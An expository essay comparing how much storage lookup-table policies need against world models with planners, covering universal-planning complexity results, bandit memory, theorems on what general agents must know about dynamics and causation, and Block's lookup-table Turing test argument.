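These figures leave out the length of the programs. None of the three methods is usable in the worst case. The model needs less storage by a factor of about 10^26, but that doesn't give the agent a practical way to choose a move.

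Planning at every step also risks an endless loop, which a table avoids. This can happen when the planner always finds a plan, but not always the shortest. Suppose there are two lamps, P and Q, and the goal is to turn on P, which takes one move. When Q is on, the planner finds the plan "turn Q off, then turn P on". When Q is off, it finds "turn Q on, then turn P on". Both plans work, but an agent that takes only the first step before planning again will switch Q on and off forever. Shortest plans prevent this because each move brings the agent one step closer to the goal.

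When a program can find shortest plans in polynomial time, as it can in the grid, the model and planner together are already small, fast and complete. Jonsson and Bäckström therefore warn against reading their theorem too negatively. It rules out a method that works for every environment, but many interesting classes of environments may still have efficient plans. They are less hopeful about Chapman's suggestion of adding memory, and report that Selman's brief study of plans with internal memory was not encouraging.

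Randomness may help more. In 2000, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström strengthened the theorem in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, showing that the hierarchy would collapse even further than the 1996 paper had stated. They also proved that, for a restricted class of problems, small and fast universal plans that use random numbers can be complete, in a sense adapted to chance. The general planning problem for that class is as hard as for unrestricted environments, so the restriction doesn't simply remove the difficulty. Their experiments were inconclusive, with a randomised planner running faster than a standard deterministic one on some problems and slower on others.

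### Compact dynamics without a compact policy

Allender and colleagues show that the problem remains even when an agent settles for less than an acceptance-complete plan, which has to succeed from every state where success is possible. They construct a family of environments with a few parents per variable and a simple reward, and prove that small circuits can't express good policies for all of them. This holds even if a good policy only has to earn a small fraction of the best possible reward, such as 1/n², where n is the number of variables.

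The construction starts from a kind of conversation called an Arthur–Merlin game. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a claim is true. Arthur has only polynomial time, but he can toss coins to choose his questions. If the claim is true, Merlin can always convince him, and if it is false, Arthur almost always rejects it. Earlier researchers had proved that Arthur can settle every question in *PSPACE* this way. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

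Allender and colleagues turn Arthur into the environment and Merlin into the agent. Each variable is one bit of Arthur's memory. At each step of a computation, a bit's new value depends on only a few nearby bits, so each variable needs only a few parents. The agent has two actions, sending Arthur a 0 or a 1, and gets a reward if Arthur accepts the claim. The best possible expected reward equals the chance that an ideal Merlin convinces Arthur.

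If a small circuit could play Merlin's part reasonably well, someone could use it to simulate the conversation many times and accept the claim if Arthur accepted it in any run. Circuits of polynomial size could then answer every question in PSPACE, which specialists consider very unlikely. The result assumes only that they can't, which is a weaker assumption than the one behind the 1996 theorem.

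These environments have small models, but no small circuit can implement a good policy for them. Earlier work had shown that calculating a good policy from such a model is hard, which left open the possibility that a short policy always exists but is difficult to find. Some problems are hard in that way. For example, a colouring of a map with three colours can be difficult to find, but it can be written down briefly.

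Both theorems describe what happens as environments grow. They don't prove that a particular system of 100 valves needs a large policy, and a designer who studies that system may find a small one.

### Storing only what the agent will need

An agent that always starts in the same state, and whose moves never fail, needs only one sequence of moves, but that sequence can be enormous. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, use the example of a binary counter. Its variables are the digits of a number. When digit i is 0 and all the lower digits are 1, action i changes digit i to 1 and the lower digits to 0. Counting from 0 to the highest 100-digit value takes 2^100 − 1 moves.

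This sequence can be written compactly with *macros*, which are names for sequences of moves. Let M1 be action 1, let M2 be "M1, action 2, M1", let M3 be "M2, action 3, M2", and so on. M100 is the whole plan, so 100 short definitions replace about 10^30 moves. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that a program can quickly find the move at any position in a plan of this kind without writing out the rest. They also prove that some plans have no compact description. An instance with such a plan may have another plan that does, but they show that it is unlikely that every solvable instance has a plan with a compact description from which a program can efficiently read off the moves.

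A universal plan stores a plan for every starting state. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson compare this with planning from a single start. A small, fast universal plan yields a compact way to generate the moves from any one start, since a program can follow it step by step in simulation, but the converse does not hold in general. In the switch environment, every solvable puzzle has a solution of at most 8n^3 + 2n moves, which is easy to store. The difficulty comes from requiring one small, fast rule to cover all the puzzles.

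This favours the caches on which Schoppers and Ginsberg partly agreed if the agent meets only a small part of the state space. Unlike a full policy table, a cache that covers scattered states must store each state's name. In the water system, each row takes 100 bits for the state and two for the move, so a cache of about 2,000 rows takes as much space as the 204,800-bit model. For one task with a predictable route, the cache could be much smaller than the model. If valves often fail, the agent strays from the route more often and needs more rows. When it reaches a state without a row, it has to guess or plan, and planning also requires the model.

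### Complex dynamics with a simple policy

The dynamics can also take too much space to store. Suppose each valve's next position depends on all 100 valves, with no pattern except that one of the four actions always opens the drain valve. The local tables now have 2^100 entries for each valve and action, and the model takes about 8 × 10^33 bits. If the task is to keep the drain open, the best policy is to take that action every time, which takes two bits to store. Allender and colleagues remark that strong assumptions about one part of a decision problem, such as its dynamics or its values, need not restrict the others.

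More tasks don't necessarily make the model worthwhile. If each of the four actions always opens a different valve, the agent can handle the four tasks of opening those valves with eight bits and no information about the other 96. But the best move for opening a fifth valve depends on the rules in a way that has no pattern, so the policy may need an entry for every state.

The bets in the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues have the opposite effect, because they force the agent's choices to depend on the dynamics. For the water system with five parents per valve, however, the table of bets is small. A goal can refer to a set of states, such as all those in which the parents of valve 7 have certain positions, so an observer who knows the parents can test one local rule at a time. The observer must find 100 × 4 × 32 = 12,800 probabilities. With 50 visits for each, the opening moves take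 640,000 bits, or 80 kilobytes. If every state is reachable from every other, the agent can act at random after its opening move, as in Cifuentes's proof, so the table doesn't need to store later moves. These 80 kilobytes determine each local probability to within about one part in 50, and therefore the dynamics of all 2^100 states. A full policy table for one ordinary goal would take 2.5 × 10^30 bits.

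## What if the environment varies instead of the goal?

So far the agent has had many goals and one set of dynamics. A delivery robot may instead have one destination in a building where different doors are locked each day. Unlike a new goal, a new set of dynamics can require a new model as well as a new table. The storage also depends on whether the agent knows which environment it is in or has to find out.

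### An agent that knows its environment

A lookup-table agent that is told which of E environments it is in needs a policy table for each environment, or E·S·log2 A bits per goal. If the environments have nothing in common, an agent that plans needs E separate models, so both totals grow in proportion to E. In the 100 by 100 grid, where each policy table takes 20,000 bits and each model takes 531,500, the tables still start to take more storage than the models at the 27th goal, regardless of the number of environments. With a single goal, the tables always take less storage than the models.

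Extra environments favor a model over policy tables only if the environments share structure. Suppose the grid has 20 doors, each of which may be open or locked. There are then 2^20 environments, about a million, and policy tables for one goal take 21 billion bits, or 2.6 gigabytes. A separate list of next cells for each environment would take 70 gigabytes. But a locked door changes only the moves into its own cell, at most four, so the agent can store one list for the grid with every door open and add the exceptions for each door. Each exception takes 15.3 bits to identify the entry that changes and 13.3 bits to give the new next cell, so a door adds at most about 114 bits. The whole model takes about 534,000 bits, or 67 kilobytes, and the agent can use it to find the dynamics of any of these environments by checking which doors are locked.

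In general, v independent switches give E = 2^v environments, but the model grows by a fixed amount per switch. The model therefore grows with the logarithm of E, while the tables grow with E. For a single goal, the tables start to take more storage than the model at the fifth door, when there are 32 tables. The switches must be independent, meaning that each one changes its own part of the dynamics regardless of the others. If every combination of doors rearranged the building without a pattern, the agent would again need a million separate models.

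A switch that the agent can see works like a part of the state that never changes. The robot's building is in effect one environment with 10,000 × 2^20 states, so the warnings about very large state spaces apply here too. In particular, many environments may be able to share one table. For example, a hundred corridors that differ only in how slippery they are can share one policy table for reaching cell 4. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) calls two environments *control-equivalent* if the same actions are optimal, or nearly so, in every state and for every goal. Such environments can share their tables, so the number of tables per goal depends on the number of groups of equivalent environments.

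### An agent that has to find out

A table indexed by state is not enough when the agent has to discover its environment. The standard example is a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two arms. Each arm has its own fixed chance of winning, which the agent doesn't know, and every pair of chances is a different environment. The machine always looks the same, so a table indexed by state has only one row, and an agent following it would pull the same arm forever.

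A history-indexed table lets the player learn, but it needs a row for every possible history. Each pull adds one of four records to the history (arm 1 or 2, win or loss), so there are 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, histories of 20 pulls. Storing one bit for the next choice after each history takes 137 gigabytes. Most of those rows are never used, because a player who follows a fixed table makes only the pulls it specifies. Only the wins and losses can vary, which leaves 2^20 histories and 131 kilobytes.

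The player needs a much smaller table if it keeps just four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. Four counts can add up to 20 in 1,771 ways, so the table takes 1,771 bits, or about 220 bytes.

The counts suffice because the order of the results contains no further information about the machine. Suppose arm 1 wins with probability p and arm 2 with probability q. If the player has seen w1 wins and l1 losses on arm 1, and w2 wins and l2 losses on arm 2, the probability of getting exactly those results from those pulls is

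p^w1 × (1 − p)^l1 × q^w2 × (1 − q)^l2.

Bayes' rule uses this number to update the player's belief in each pair (p, q), so two histories with the same counts lead to the same beliefs. The player's choices of arm give no further evidence about the pair, since they depend only on earlier results. With the same beliefs and the same number of pulls left, the same choice is best. If the machine's odds drifted over time, recent results would matter more, and the counts would no longer be enough to determine the player's beliefs.

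This is an instance of the classical result that an agent's current beliefs are enough for optimal control, as Nayebi (2026) summarises it in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. When the environment has hidden states as well as unknown dynamics, the beliefs must cover both together. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) takes this approach to an unknown change in the dynamics. It proves that, with a fixed number of steps left, the best achievable value is the maximum of a set of functions linear in these joint beliefs. Standard planning methods for hidden states rely on that property, so they still apply.

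The player has less to remember when fewer environments are possible. Suppose one arm wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the player doesn't know which is which. A win on arm 1 or a loss on arm 2 multiplies the odds that arm 1 is the better one by four, and the other two results divide them by four. The player therefore needs to remember only the difference between the number of results favouring arm 1 and the number favouring arm 2, which has 21 possible values after 20 pulls.

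The player stores a fixed table and a *working memory* that changes as it plays. A full history of 20 pulls takes 40 bits of working memory, and the four counts take 11. The table needs a row for every possible content of the working memory, so each extra bit of memory can double the table. The player can also replace the table with a planner that chooses each pull from the counts and the player's initial beliefs about the two arms, by working backwards from the last pull.

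### What the memory has to tell apart

Yamin and colleagues prove that their agent needs some working memory. The agent always sees its current state and its goal, but nobody tells it which environment it is in. It chooses its actions based on the goal and a memory, which can be any summary of its history up to and including the current state.

Their first theorem concerns pairs of environments that call for incompatible actions. For each such pair, it assumes that there is a goal and a *bottleneck* state where the following hold:

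- In each environment, every policy close enough to optimal reaches the bottleneck at a certain time with probability at least ρ.
- Each environment has its own set of good actions at the bottleneck, and the two sets have no action in common.
- Every good action is worth at least some fixed amount, the *value gap*, more than every other action.

Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. By the theorem, if the agent's return is always within ½ × ρ × γ^T × gap of the best possible, where T is the latest time at which the agent reaches the bottleneck, then its memory at the bottleneck must differ between the two environments. This is because an agent with the same memory would choose the same actions in both environments, and no action is good in both.

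Suppose ρ is 1, γ is 0.99, the bottleneck comes at step 10 in both environments, and the value gap is 0.5. The condition allows a shortfall of up to 0.226. An agent with a shortfall of 0.05 can take a bad action at the bottleneck at most 11% of the time. If both environments were equally likely beforehand, someone who looked at the agent's memory could therefore tell them apart at least 89% of the time.

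This theorem requires good performance in every environment and for every goal. Nayebi proves a version for average performance, in which an agent bets on whether certain observations will follow certain actions. Suppose the observations have an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The best bet after one history succeeds only a quarter as often as the best bet after the other history, if the agent makes it there. Averaged over the two histories, the agent loses 37.5% of the best possible success rate. If its average loss over all its bets is 1%, confusions this bad can affect at most 2.7% of cases. The result also covers environment changes that reverse the best bet.

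### When E environments require log2 E bits

The theorem of Yamin and colleagues doesn't imply that the memory needs at least log2 E bits, even if every pair of the E environments is incompatible. Each pair may have its own goal and its own bottleneck, so the theorem doesn't show that the memory needs different content for each environment.

If all the pairs share one goal and one bottleneck, the number of environments, E, can't exceed the number of actions, because each environment needs a set of good actions that overlaps with none of the others. With four actions, that is at most four environments and two bits.

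If the bottlenecks differ, the agent may never need to store all the information about its environment at once. Suppose the robot's route passes 20 doors, and a notice just before each one shows whether to go through it or around it. Any two of the million environments require different moves somewhere, but the robot needs only one bit of memory, which it can reuse at every door because it can forget each notice once it has passed.

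An agent that always plays optimally needs the full log2 E bits when it finishes exploring before it learns its goal, is then in the same state in every environment, and, for every pair of environments, could be given a goal for which no first move is optimal in both. Wentworth's argument then applies with the environment as the unknown system, so the agent needs a different memory for each of the E environments.

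For example, suppose each of 20 gates has a hidden switch that determines whether the left or the right lever opens it. The agent can test the gates, and then someone names one that it must open on the first attempt. Any two environments differ in at least one switch, and the goal of opening that gate separates them, so the agent needs log2 2^20 = 20 bits of memory. If it knew beforehand which gate it would have to open, it would need only one bit.

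The agent needs somewhat less memory if it is allowed some errors. If it may pull the wrong lever 5% of the time for each gate, its memory must still contain at least 0.71 bits about each switch, or about 14 bits in total. The reduction can be larger when each goal separates only one pair of environments. The agent can then store a short random fingerprint of its environment, which will seldom match both environments in the pair.

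These 20 bits are working memory. A table that gives a lever for every combination of memory state and gate has 20 × 2^20 entries, or 21 million bits, even though a program could just read the bit for the named gate. An agent with a small working memory can therefore still need a very large table. log2 E can also underestimate the working memory when the evidence is uncertain. In the bandit with two possible environments, one bit would be enough if a single pull revealed the environment, but a player with many pulls left has to distinguish 21 levels of confidence.

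### A fork with reversed controls

Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems in a small gridworld where a corridor forks into one arm going up and another going down. The goal is to reach the end of a given arm. In half of the episodes, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, and nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped. An agent that always makes the same move at the fork for a given goal can succeed in at most half of the episodes.

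They trained neural networks with and without memory for 5,000 episodes, with eight runs of each type. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped, and a decoder network to predict the next cell from the same activity and the chosen move. The baseline in the last column is the error from always predicting the most common next cell.

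| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on return visits to the fork | Decoder error at the fork (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three observations and two moves | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent network, sees states and moves | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, knows the environment | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
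| Recurrent network, knows the environment | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

The agent without memory did even worse than 50% because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent networks, which update an internal memory at every step, did much better but still failed about a quarter of the time. The recurrent network that knew the environment did no better, so these failures probably occurred because such networks are hard to train.

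On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the four agents that weren't told the environment, so the experiment doesn't quite test the first theorem. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each environment, which goes straight to the goal and passes the fork only once. A wrong turn lowers the return by about 0.04, so even an agent that guesses evenly loses about 0.02 in each environment, while the theorem allows a loss of only about 0.01. No agent can meet that condition in this gridworld, because the evidence about which environment it is in comes only after its first choice at the fork. The results for return visits still support the broader idea that agents that succeed in both environments remember which one they are in.

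### Does the memory contain the dynamics?

The second theorem of Yamin and colleagues gives conditions for reconstructing the dynamics from the memory. It adds *probe goals*, which test the result of a single move. For instance, the value of the probe "be in cell 3 after this move" is the probability of landing in cell 3. Suppose a fixed program can use the memory to predict the value of every probe, for every action and in every environment, to within ε. Then a decoder can turn the memory and an action into probabilities for the next state, with an error of at most 2ε on the tests that the probes measure. If the probes match those tests only approximately, the mismatch adds to the error. If small errors in the dynamics also cause only small errors in planning, the agent could plan with the decoded dynamics.

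This result depends mostly on the assumption. A program that can predict every probe already contains a one-step model for the current state, and the first theorem does not guarantee that a successful agent has one. The decoder may also contain much more information than the memory does. In the proof, it finds some history that would have produced the same memory and returns the dynamics that held in that history, so the dynamics of all the environments must be built into it in advance. In the gridworld, the memory has to supply only the agent's position and one bit for the controls. By contrast, the extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues for a fixed environment has no built-in dynamics.

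In a related result, Nayebi shows that an agent's behavior alone may not reveal the probabilities behind its bets, even if it always bets optimally at even odds. Each such bet shows only whether an event is more or less likely than not. Nayebi constructs environments in which the best bets are all the same but the probabilities differ. If the agent can also bet on the same event at several odds, an observer can estimate the probabilities. With ten evenly spaced odds and perfect bets, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

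### Changes in cause and effect

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem again concerns an agent that knows what has changed in its environment. The environment consists of variables that influence each other, and the agent makes one decision that affects its reward but none of the other variables the reward depends on. This covers labeling a picture but not moving through a grid. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to decisions that affect the environment.

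The agent has to cope with every *local intervention*, a change to one or more variables that doesn't depend on the values of the others. For example, an intervention might set a variable to a fixed value, add a constant to it, or swap "yes" and "no". The agent must also cope with every *mixture*, where the intervention is chosen at random. Mixtures of interventions that set every variable can produce any probability distribution over the variables, so this family is very large.

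Richens and Everitt show that an observer who knows the payoff function can recover a *causal model* from the agent's best decisions under all these shifts. The model states which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It covers every variable that influences the payoff, including ones the agent never sees. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as one where a variable changes how much another varies but not the average payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

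The observer again looks for the point where the agent's decision switches. Suppose a tank is full 70% of the time when its inlet valve is open. The agent earns a reward for guessing correctly whether the tank is full, without seeing the tank or the valve. To measure the 70%, the observer varies the probability q that someone opens the valve; otherwise, someone empties the tank. The tank is then full with probability 0.7q, so the agent switches its guess from "empty" to "full" when q passes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. Dividing 0.5 by that value of q gives the 0.7.

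A similar mixture, in which someone either shuts the valve or fills the tank, shows that the tank is full 20% of the time when the valve is forced shut. Forcing the valve changes how often the tank is full, so the valve must affect the tank. A third mixture, in which someone either leaves everything alone or empties the tank, shows that the tank is normally full 60% of the time. Because 60% is four fifths of the way from 20% to 70%, the valve must normally be open 80% of the time. Three switching points therefore determine the whole causal model.

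A table over all the shifts would be much larger. An intervention can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, reverse it, or set it to either value, so two variables have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and 100 variables have 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60. With two variables, if the probabilities in a mixture are multiples of a tenth, there are 3,268,760 mixtures, and a table with one guess for each takes 409 kilobytes. If they are multiples of a hundredth, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 mixtures. The theorem allows any probabilities, so a table with a row for every mixture would be infinite.

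Almost all of this table is redundant. The causal model for the valve and tank has only three probabilities and one causal link. The table contains this model, as it did for the bets on transitions, and three lists of 100 guesses are enough to locate each switching point to within 0.01.

Richens and Everitt chose shifts that the agent knows about because these make the agent's task easier. An agent that succeeds without being told about a shift could also succeed if told, by ignoring the information. An agent that isn't told therefore needs at least the same causal knowledge as one that is, and it also needs working memory to identify the shift.

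### Why new environments demand more than new goals

Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with their 2025 result on goals and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their argument uses a state with two variables that change in the same time step, one of which affects the other. A dynamics model that gives the joint probabilities of the two variables at the next step is enough to plan for any goal. But almost any such probabilities are compatible with either variable affecting the other.

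The tank shows the difference. The joint probabilities are as follows.

| | Tank full | Tank empty |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Valve shut | 0.04 | 0.16 |

These numbers would be the same if the tank controlled the valve, with the tank full 60% of the time and the valve open 93% of the time when the tank was full and 60% when it was empty. But the two cases differ if someone forces the valve shut. If the valve controls the tank, the chance that the tank is full drops to 20%, and the agent should guess "empty". If the tank controls the valve, the chance stays at 60%, and the agent should guess "full". An agent with only the joint probabilities can't tell which guess is right. Nayebi likewise notes that transition probabilities don't generally reveal causal relations between parts of the same state.

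Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find the best decisions under any shift and for any payoff that depends on the model's variables. An agent that copes with every shift for one payoff therefore has the information it needs for other payoffs that depend on the same variables.

"Strictly more" can mean only a few more bits. For the valve and tank, the missing knowledge is one bit, the direction of the effect. With N variables and no hidden common causes, the joint probabilities and an order from causes to effects determine the result of every intervention. There are N! possible orders, so the causal knowledge adds at most log2(N!) bits. For 100 variables, that is about 525 bits, while the probabilities in the water system's model take 204,800. In that system, each valve responds only to the positions at the previous step, so there are no effects within a step and no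 order to learn.

The extra knowledge is also necessary only if the shifts are varied enough. For example, the robot can cope with all 2^20 combinations of locked doors without learning anything about why they are locked. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the complete model.

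## At what family size can a table no longer be stored?

B bits of storage can hold B / (S·log2 A) policy tables. On the 100 by 100 grid, each table takes 20,000 bits, so one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) holds 400 million of them. The tables together take more space than the shared model from the 27th goal on, but tables for all 10,000 single-cell goals would still fill only 1/40,000 of the terabyte.

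Whether the tables fit therefore depends mainly on how fast the family grows. Suppose it takes L bits to state a goal, and every string of L bits is a different goal. Tables for the whole family then take 2^L × S·log2 A bits, so the longest statements that the budget can cover have

L = log2( B / (S·log2 A) )

bits. For the grid and one terabyte, that is 28.6 bits, slightly more than it takes to name two cells. Each further bit doubles the size of the tables, so a budget a thousand times as large adds only ten bits. An agent with a model and a planner needs just L bits of memory to hold its current goal, however many other goals the family contains.

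### Families of goals on one grid

The next table compares several families on the 100 by 100 grid. Moves never fail, and the agent must always finish in as few steps as possible. The last column gives the size of a smaller set of tables that several tasks can share if the agent also does simple bookkeeping.

| Task family | Number of tasks | Separate table for each task | Shared tables |
|---|---|---|---|
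| Reach one given cell | 10,000 | 25 MB | 25 MB |
| Reach either of two given cells | 50 million | 125 GB | 200 MB |
| Reach any cell in a given set | 2 × 10^3,010 | 5 × 10^3,013 bytes | 200 MB |
| Visit two given cells in order | 100 million | 500 GB | 25 MB |
| Visit ten given cells in order | 10^40 | 2.5 × 10^44 bytes | 25 MB |
| Visit every site in any set chosen from 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.7 TB | 10 GB |
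| Visit every site in any set chosen from 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2.75 PB | 16 TB |

The dynamics model takes 66 kilobytes in every row.

An agent can reach the nearest cell in any set if it stores the distance between every two cells. At 14 bits per distance, this takes 175 megabytes, in addition to the 25 megabytes of single-cell tables. The agent compares the distances to the cells in the set and follows the policy table for the closest one. A phone can therefore hold tables that cover about 10^3,010 tasks. The method can fail if moves sometimes push the agent sideways. The agent may then do best to walk between two targets and head for whichever one it drifts towards, but it can't work this out from the distances to single cells.

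The same contrast appears when the agent must visit ten cells in a given order. There are 10^40 such sequences, and a separate table for each would have 100,000 rows. But an agent with the single-cell tables can use the table for each waypoint in turn, switching to the next when it arrives. Besides those tables, it needs only a four-bit counter to track its stage and 133 bits to hold the list of waypoints.

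Reusing the tables works because each waypoint is a single cell. The agent ends each leg in the same place whichever route it takes, so it can treat the legs separately. If it has to collect a parcel from any of three depots and take it to a customer, the nearest depot may be far from the customer, so the agent has to add the two distances for each depot and choose the smallest total.

Visiting a set of sites in any order is harder. Suppose a courier robot has a fixed list of 30 sites, and each day someone chooses which of them it must visit. There are 2^30 possible choices, each with its own policy table. After each visit, the remaining sites form another set in the family, so the robot switches to the table for that set. Together, the tables take 2.7 terabytes. This total doubles with each site added to the list, so one terabyte can hold the tables for at most 28 sites, and 40 sites require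 2.75 petabytes.

The robot can save space by storing the next site to visit instead of the next move, and using the single-cell tables to get there. If it always starts at one of the sites, it needs an entry for each site it might be at and each set of other sites still to visit. For 30 sites, that is 30 × 2^29 entries of five bits each, or 10 gigabytes. For 40 sites, each entry needs six bits, and the table takes about 16 terabytes. These tables are hundreds of times smaller than the separate ones, but their size still roughly doubles with each added site.

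With the model, the planner's work grows in the same way. The list of 30 sites adds only 400 bits to the model, but the planner has to find the shortest route through the chosen sites, which is a version of the travelling-salesman problem. Thirty sites have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders. A planner can avoid checking them all by finding the best route through each small set of sites and using the results for larger sets. This takes up to about 30² × 2^30, or 10^12, steps for 30 sites and nearly 2 × 10^15 for 40, and needs about as much working memory as the shared tables. No known method avoids rapid growth in the worst case, although practical programs often solve much larger problems.

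If the robot doesn't have to take the shortest route, it can visit the sites in the order they appear on its list. The 25 megabytes of single-cell tables are then enough for any number of sites.

### Counting the goals in the 2025 theorem

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers every goal up to depth n. In the four-cell corridor, a sub-goal pairs one of three times (now, next or eventually) with one of the 2^8 = 256 sets of state-action combinations. That gives 768 sub-goals and 768^n sequences of length n. Any set of these sequences can serve as the alternatives in a goal, so there are 2^(768^n) goals. For n = 2, this number has 177,555 digits.

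Cifuentes gives growth rates for any environment, ignoring the choice of time. The number of goals in the whole family grows as 2^(2^(n·S·A)), doubly exponentially in n. The number of goals with at most two alternatives, which Cifuentes calls goals of *width* two, grows as 2^(2n·S·A), singly exponentially in n. The following figures are for the test environment, which has 20 states and 5 actions. They use goals of depth 101, which allow 50 visits to each transition.

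| Goals the agent must handle | Number of goals | Table of opening moves |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | about 2^(2^10,100) | impossible |
| Goals with at most two alternatives | about 10^6,081 | impossible |
| Goals used in the 2025 proof | 100,000 | 12.5 KB |

Restricting the width makes the family far smaller, but a table with a row for every goal would still be much too large. Even at depth 1, this environment has about 10^60 width-two goals. But the proof of Cifuentes's version also needs only a few of them. With 50 visits, about 100 goals per transition are enough, so a table of opening moves takes about 25 kilobytes.

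The doubly exponential count greatly exaggerates how much the agent has to do. A sub-goal can accept every state and every action, so that it is always met. At depth n, 3^n sequences consist entirely of such sub-goals, and a goal that offers any of them as an alternative can't be failed. If a depth-2 goal is chosen by tossing a coin for each possible sequence, the chance of leaving out all nine of these is 1 in 512, so an agent that always goes left succeeds at more than 99.8% of these goals. At depth 3, all but about one goal in 134 million are impossible to fail. The theorem requires good performance on every goal, so succeeding at the trivial ones isn't enough.

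Many formulas also express the same goal. For example, "be in cell 3 next, or be in cell 4 next" means the same as "be in cell 3 or 4 next". Richens and colleagues merge alternatives this way in their proof about next-step goals. In the corridor, merging reduces any goal of depth 1 to at most one set for "now", one for "next" and one for "eventually". The 2^768 formulas therefore have at most 2^24, or about 17 million, different meanings.

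At greater depths, merging doesn't make the family small enough for a table. A goal can specify the exact sequence of states and actions that must occur over the next n steps, and any set of these sequences can serve as alternatives within one goal. With four states and two actions, there are 8^3 = 512 possible three-step sequences, so at least 2^512, or about 10^154, goals of depth 3 differ in meaning. Some sequences can't occur in the corridor, where one step can't lead from cell 1 to cell 4. But the number that can occur still grows exponentially with depth, so the number of goals still grows doubly exponentially.

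A planner can't handle the complete family either, because most goals in the family take too long to state. Picking out one of 2^512 goals takes about 512 bits. A typical goal takes 8^10 bits, or 134 megabytes, at depth 10 and more than 10^45 bits at depth 50. No physical agent could receive most goals at depth 50, whether it used a table or a model.

The theorem holds despite this objection because its proof needs only 100,000 goals, all of which can have short names. Each name consists of the transition and the number of successes that separates the two bets, and takes about 17 bits. An agent can use the name to find the right row in the table without reading the full formula.

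Richens and colleagues expect that many other small sets of goals would also be enough to determine the dynamics. They suggest that training on simple tasks could therefore give an agent the knowledge it needs, in principle, for any task.

### Families that never stop growing

For any finite family in a finite environment, a large enough table can perform arbitrarily close to the best possible agent. But for some families that grow without limit, no finite table is enough.

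Suppose an agent has to navigate a series of open square grids. The first is 100 cells wide, and each one after that is ten times as wide as the last. The agent has a table that covers every combination of start and goal in the first grid. When the table has no row for the agent's situation, it takes its *default action*, which is to go right.

| Width of grid | Combinations of start and goal | Share in which the agent reaches the goal |
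|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^8 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10^12 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 10^16 | 0.005% |

In the larger grids, the agent succeeds only if the goal is in its own row and not to its left. Extending the table to cover the second grid would leave the same problem in the third.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. The agent's input at each step includes its starting point, its goal and what has happened so far. A finite table has rows for only finitely many combinations of start and goal. For any other combination, no row matches, so the agent always takes the default action. The agent's chances of success, added up over all combinations, can therefore exceed the default's total by at most the number of combinations in the table. That number stays fixed as the family grows, so the table's total can't grow at a faster rate than the default's.

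A policy whose total grows faster than every default's therefore can't be a finite table. If such a policy runs on a *finite automaton*, we can also prove something about the automaton's structure. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads its input one character at a time. Each character moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one. Its internal state at the end of the input determines the agent's action.

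At least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Otherwise, all but finitely many inputs would lead to the same action, and the policy would be a table with a default. The automaton has finitely many internal states, so it revisits a state while reading any sufficiently long input, which makes a loop in its path. Repeating the characters read around the loop produces longer inputs that lead to the same action. The automaton must therefore contain such a loop, called a *classifying loop*, for each of at least two actions.

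The theorem guarantees very little structure. An automaton that implements a finite table with a default already has one classifying loop, because it stays in a default state once the input no longer matches any row. The theorem guarantees only one more, and the two loops may share the same states. For example, an automaton that chooses left after an even number of characters and right after an odd number needs only two states and alternates between them. It satisfies the theorem's conclusion, although its choices may be useless.

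A very successful automaton may need only a few states. On the open grids, suppose the input begins with the agent's column and the goal's column, one pair of digits at a time, followed by their rows in the same format. The first pair that differs shows which way to go. Six internal states are enough, one for each of the four directions, one for "no difference yet" in the columns and one for the same in the rows. Once the automaton finds a direction, it stays in that state for the rest of the input, which provides the required loops. It reaches every goal in every grid, but it has no transition probabilities and doesn't search for a route.

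The theorem also holds for automata with an unlimited stack of memory. It doesn't give the family size at which a given table stops being enough, so an agent that faces only the first few grids could still use a table.

### A table for conversation

Since at least 1981, philosophers have argued about lookup tables too large to build, mainly in connection with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that passes an hour-long test by lookup. Its programmers prepare one sensible reply to every sentence the judge might type first, then one to everything the judge might type next, and so on for enough turns to fill the hour. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

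Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. If so, sensible replies aren't sufficient for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces them.

The hour limit is necessary because a finite table can't cover a conversation of unlimited length. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the judges mustn't compare their conversations, or they might notice that the same table governs them all. The table also has to store a time for each character. Otherwise, the machine might answer a hard sum as quickly as an easy one, which would reveal that it's a machine.

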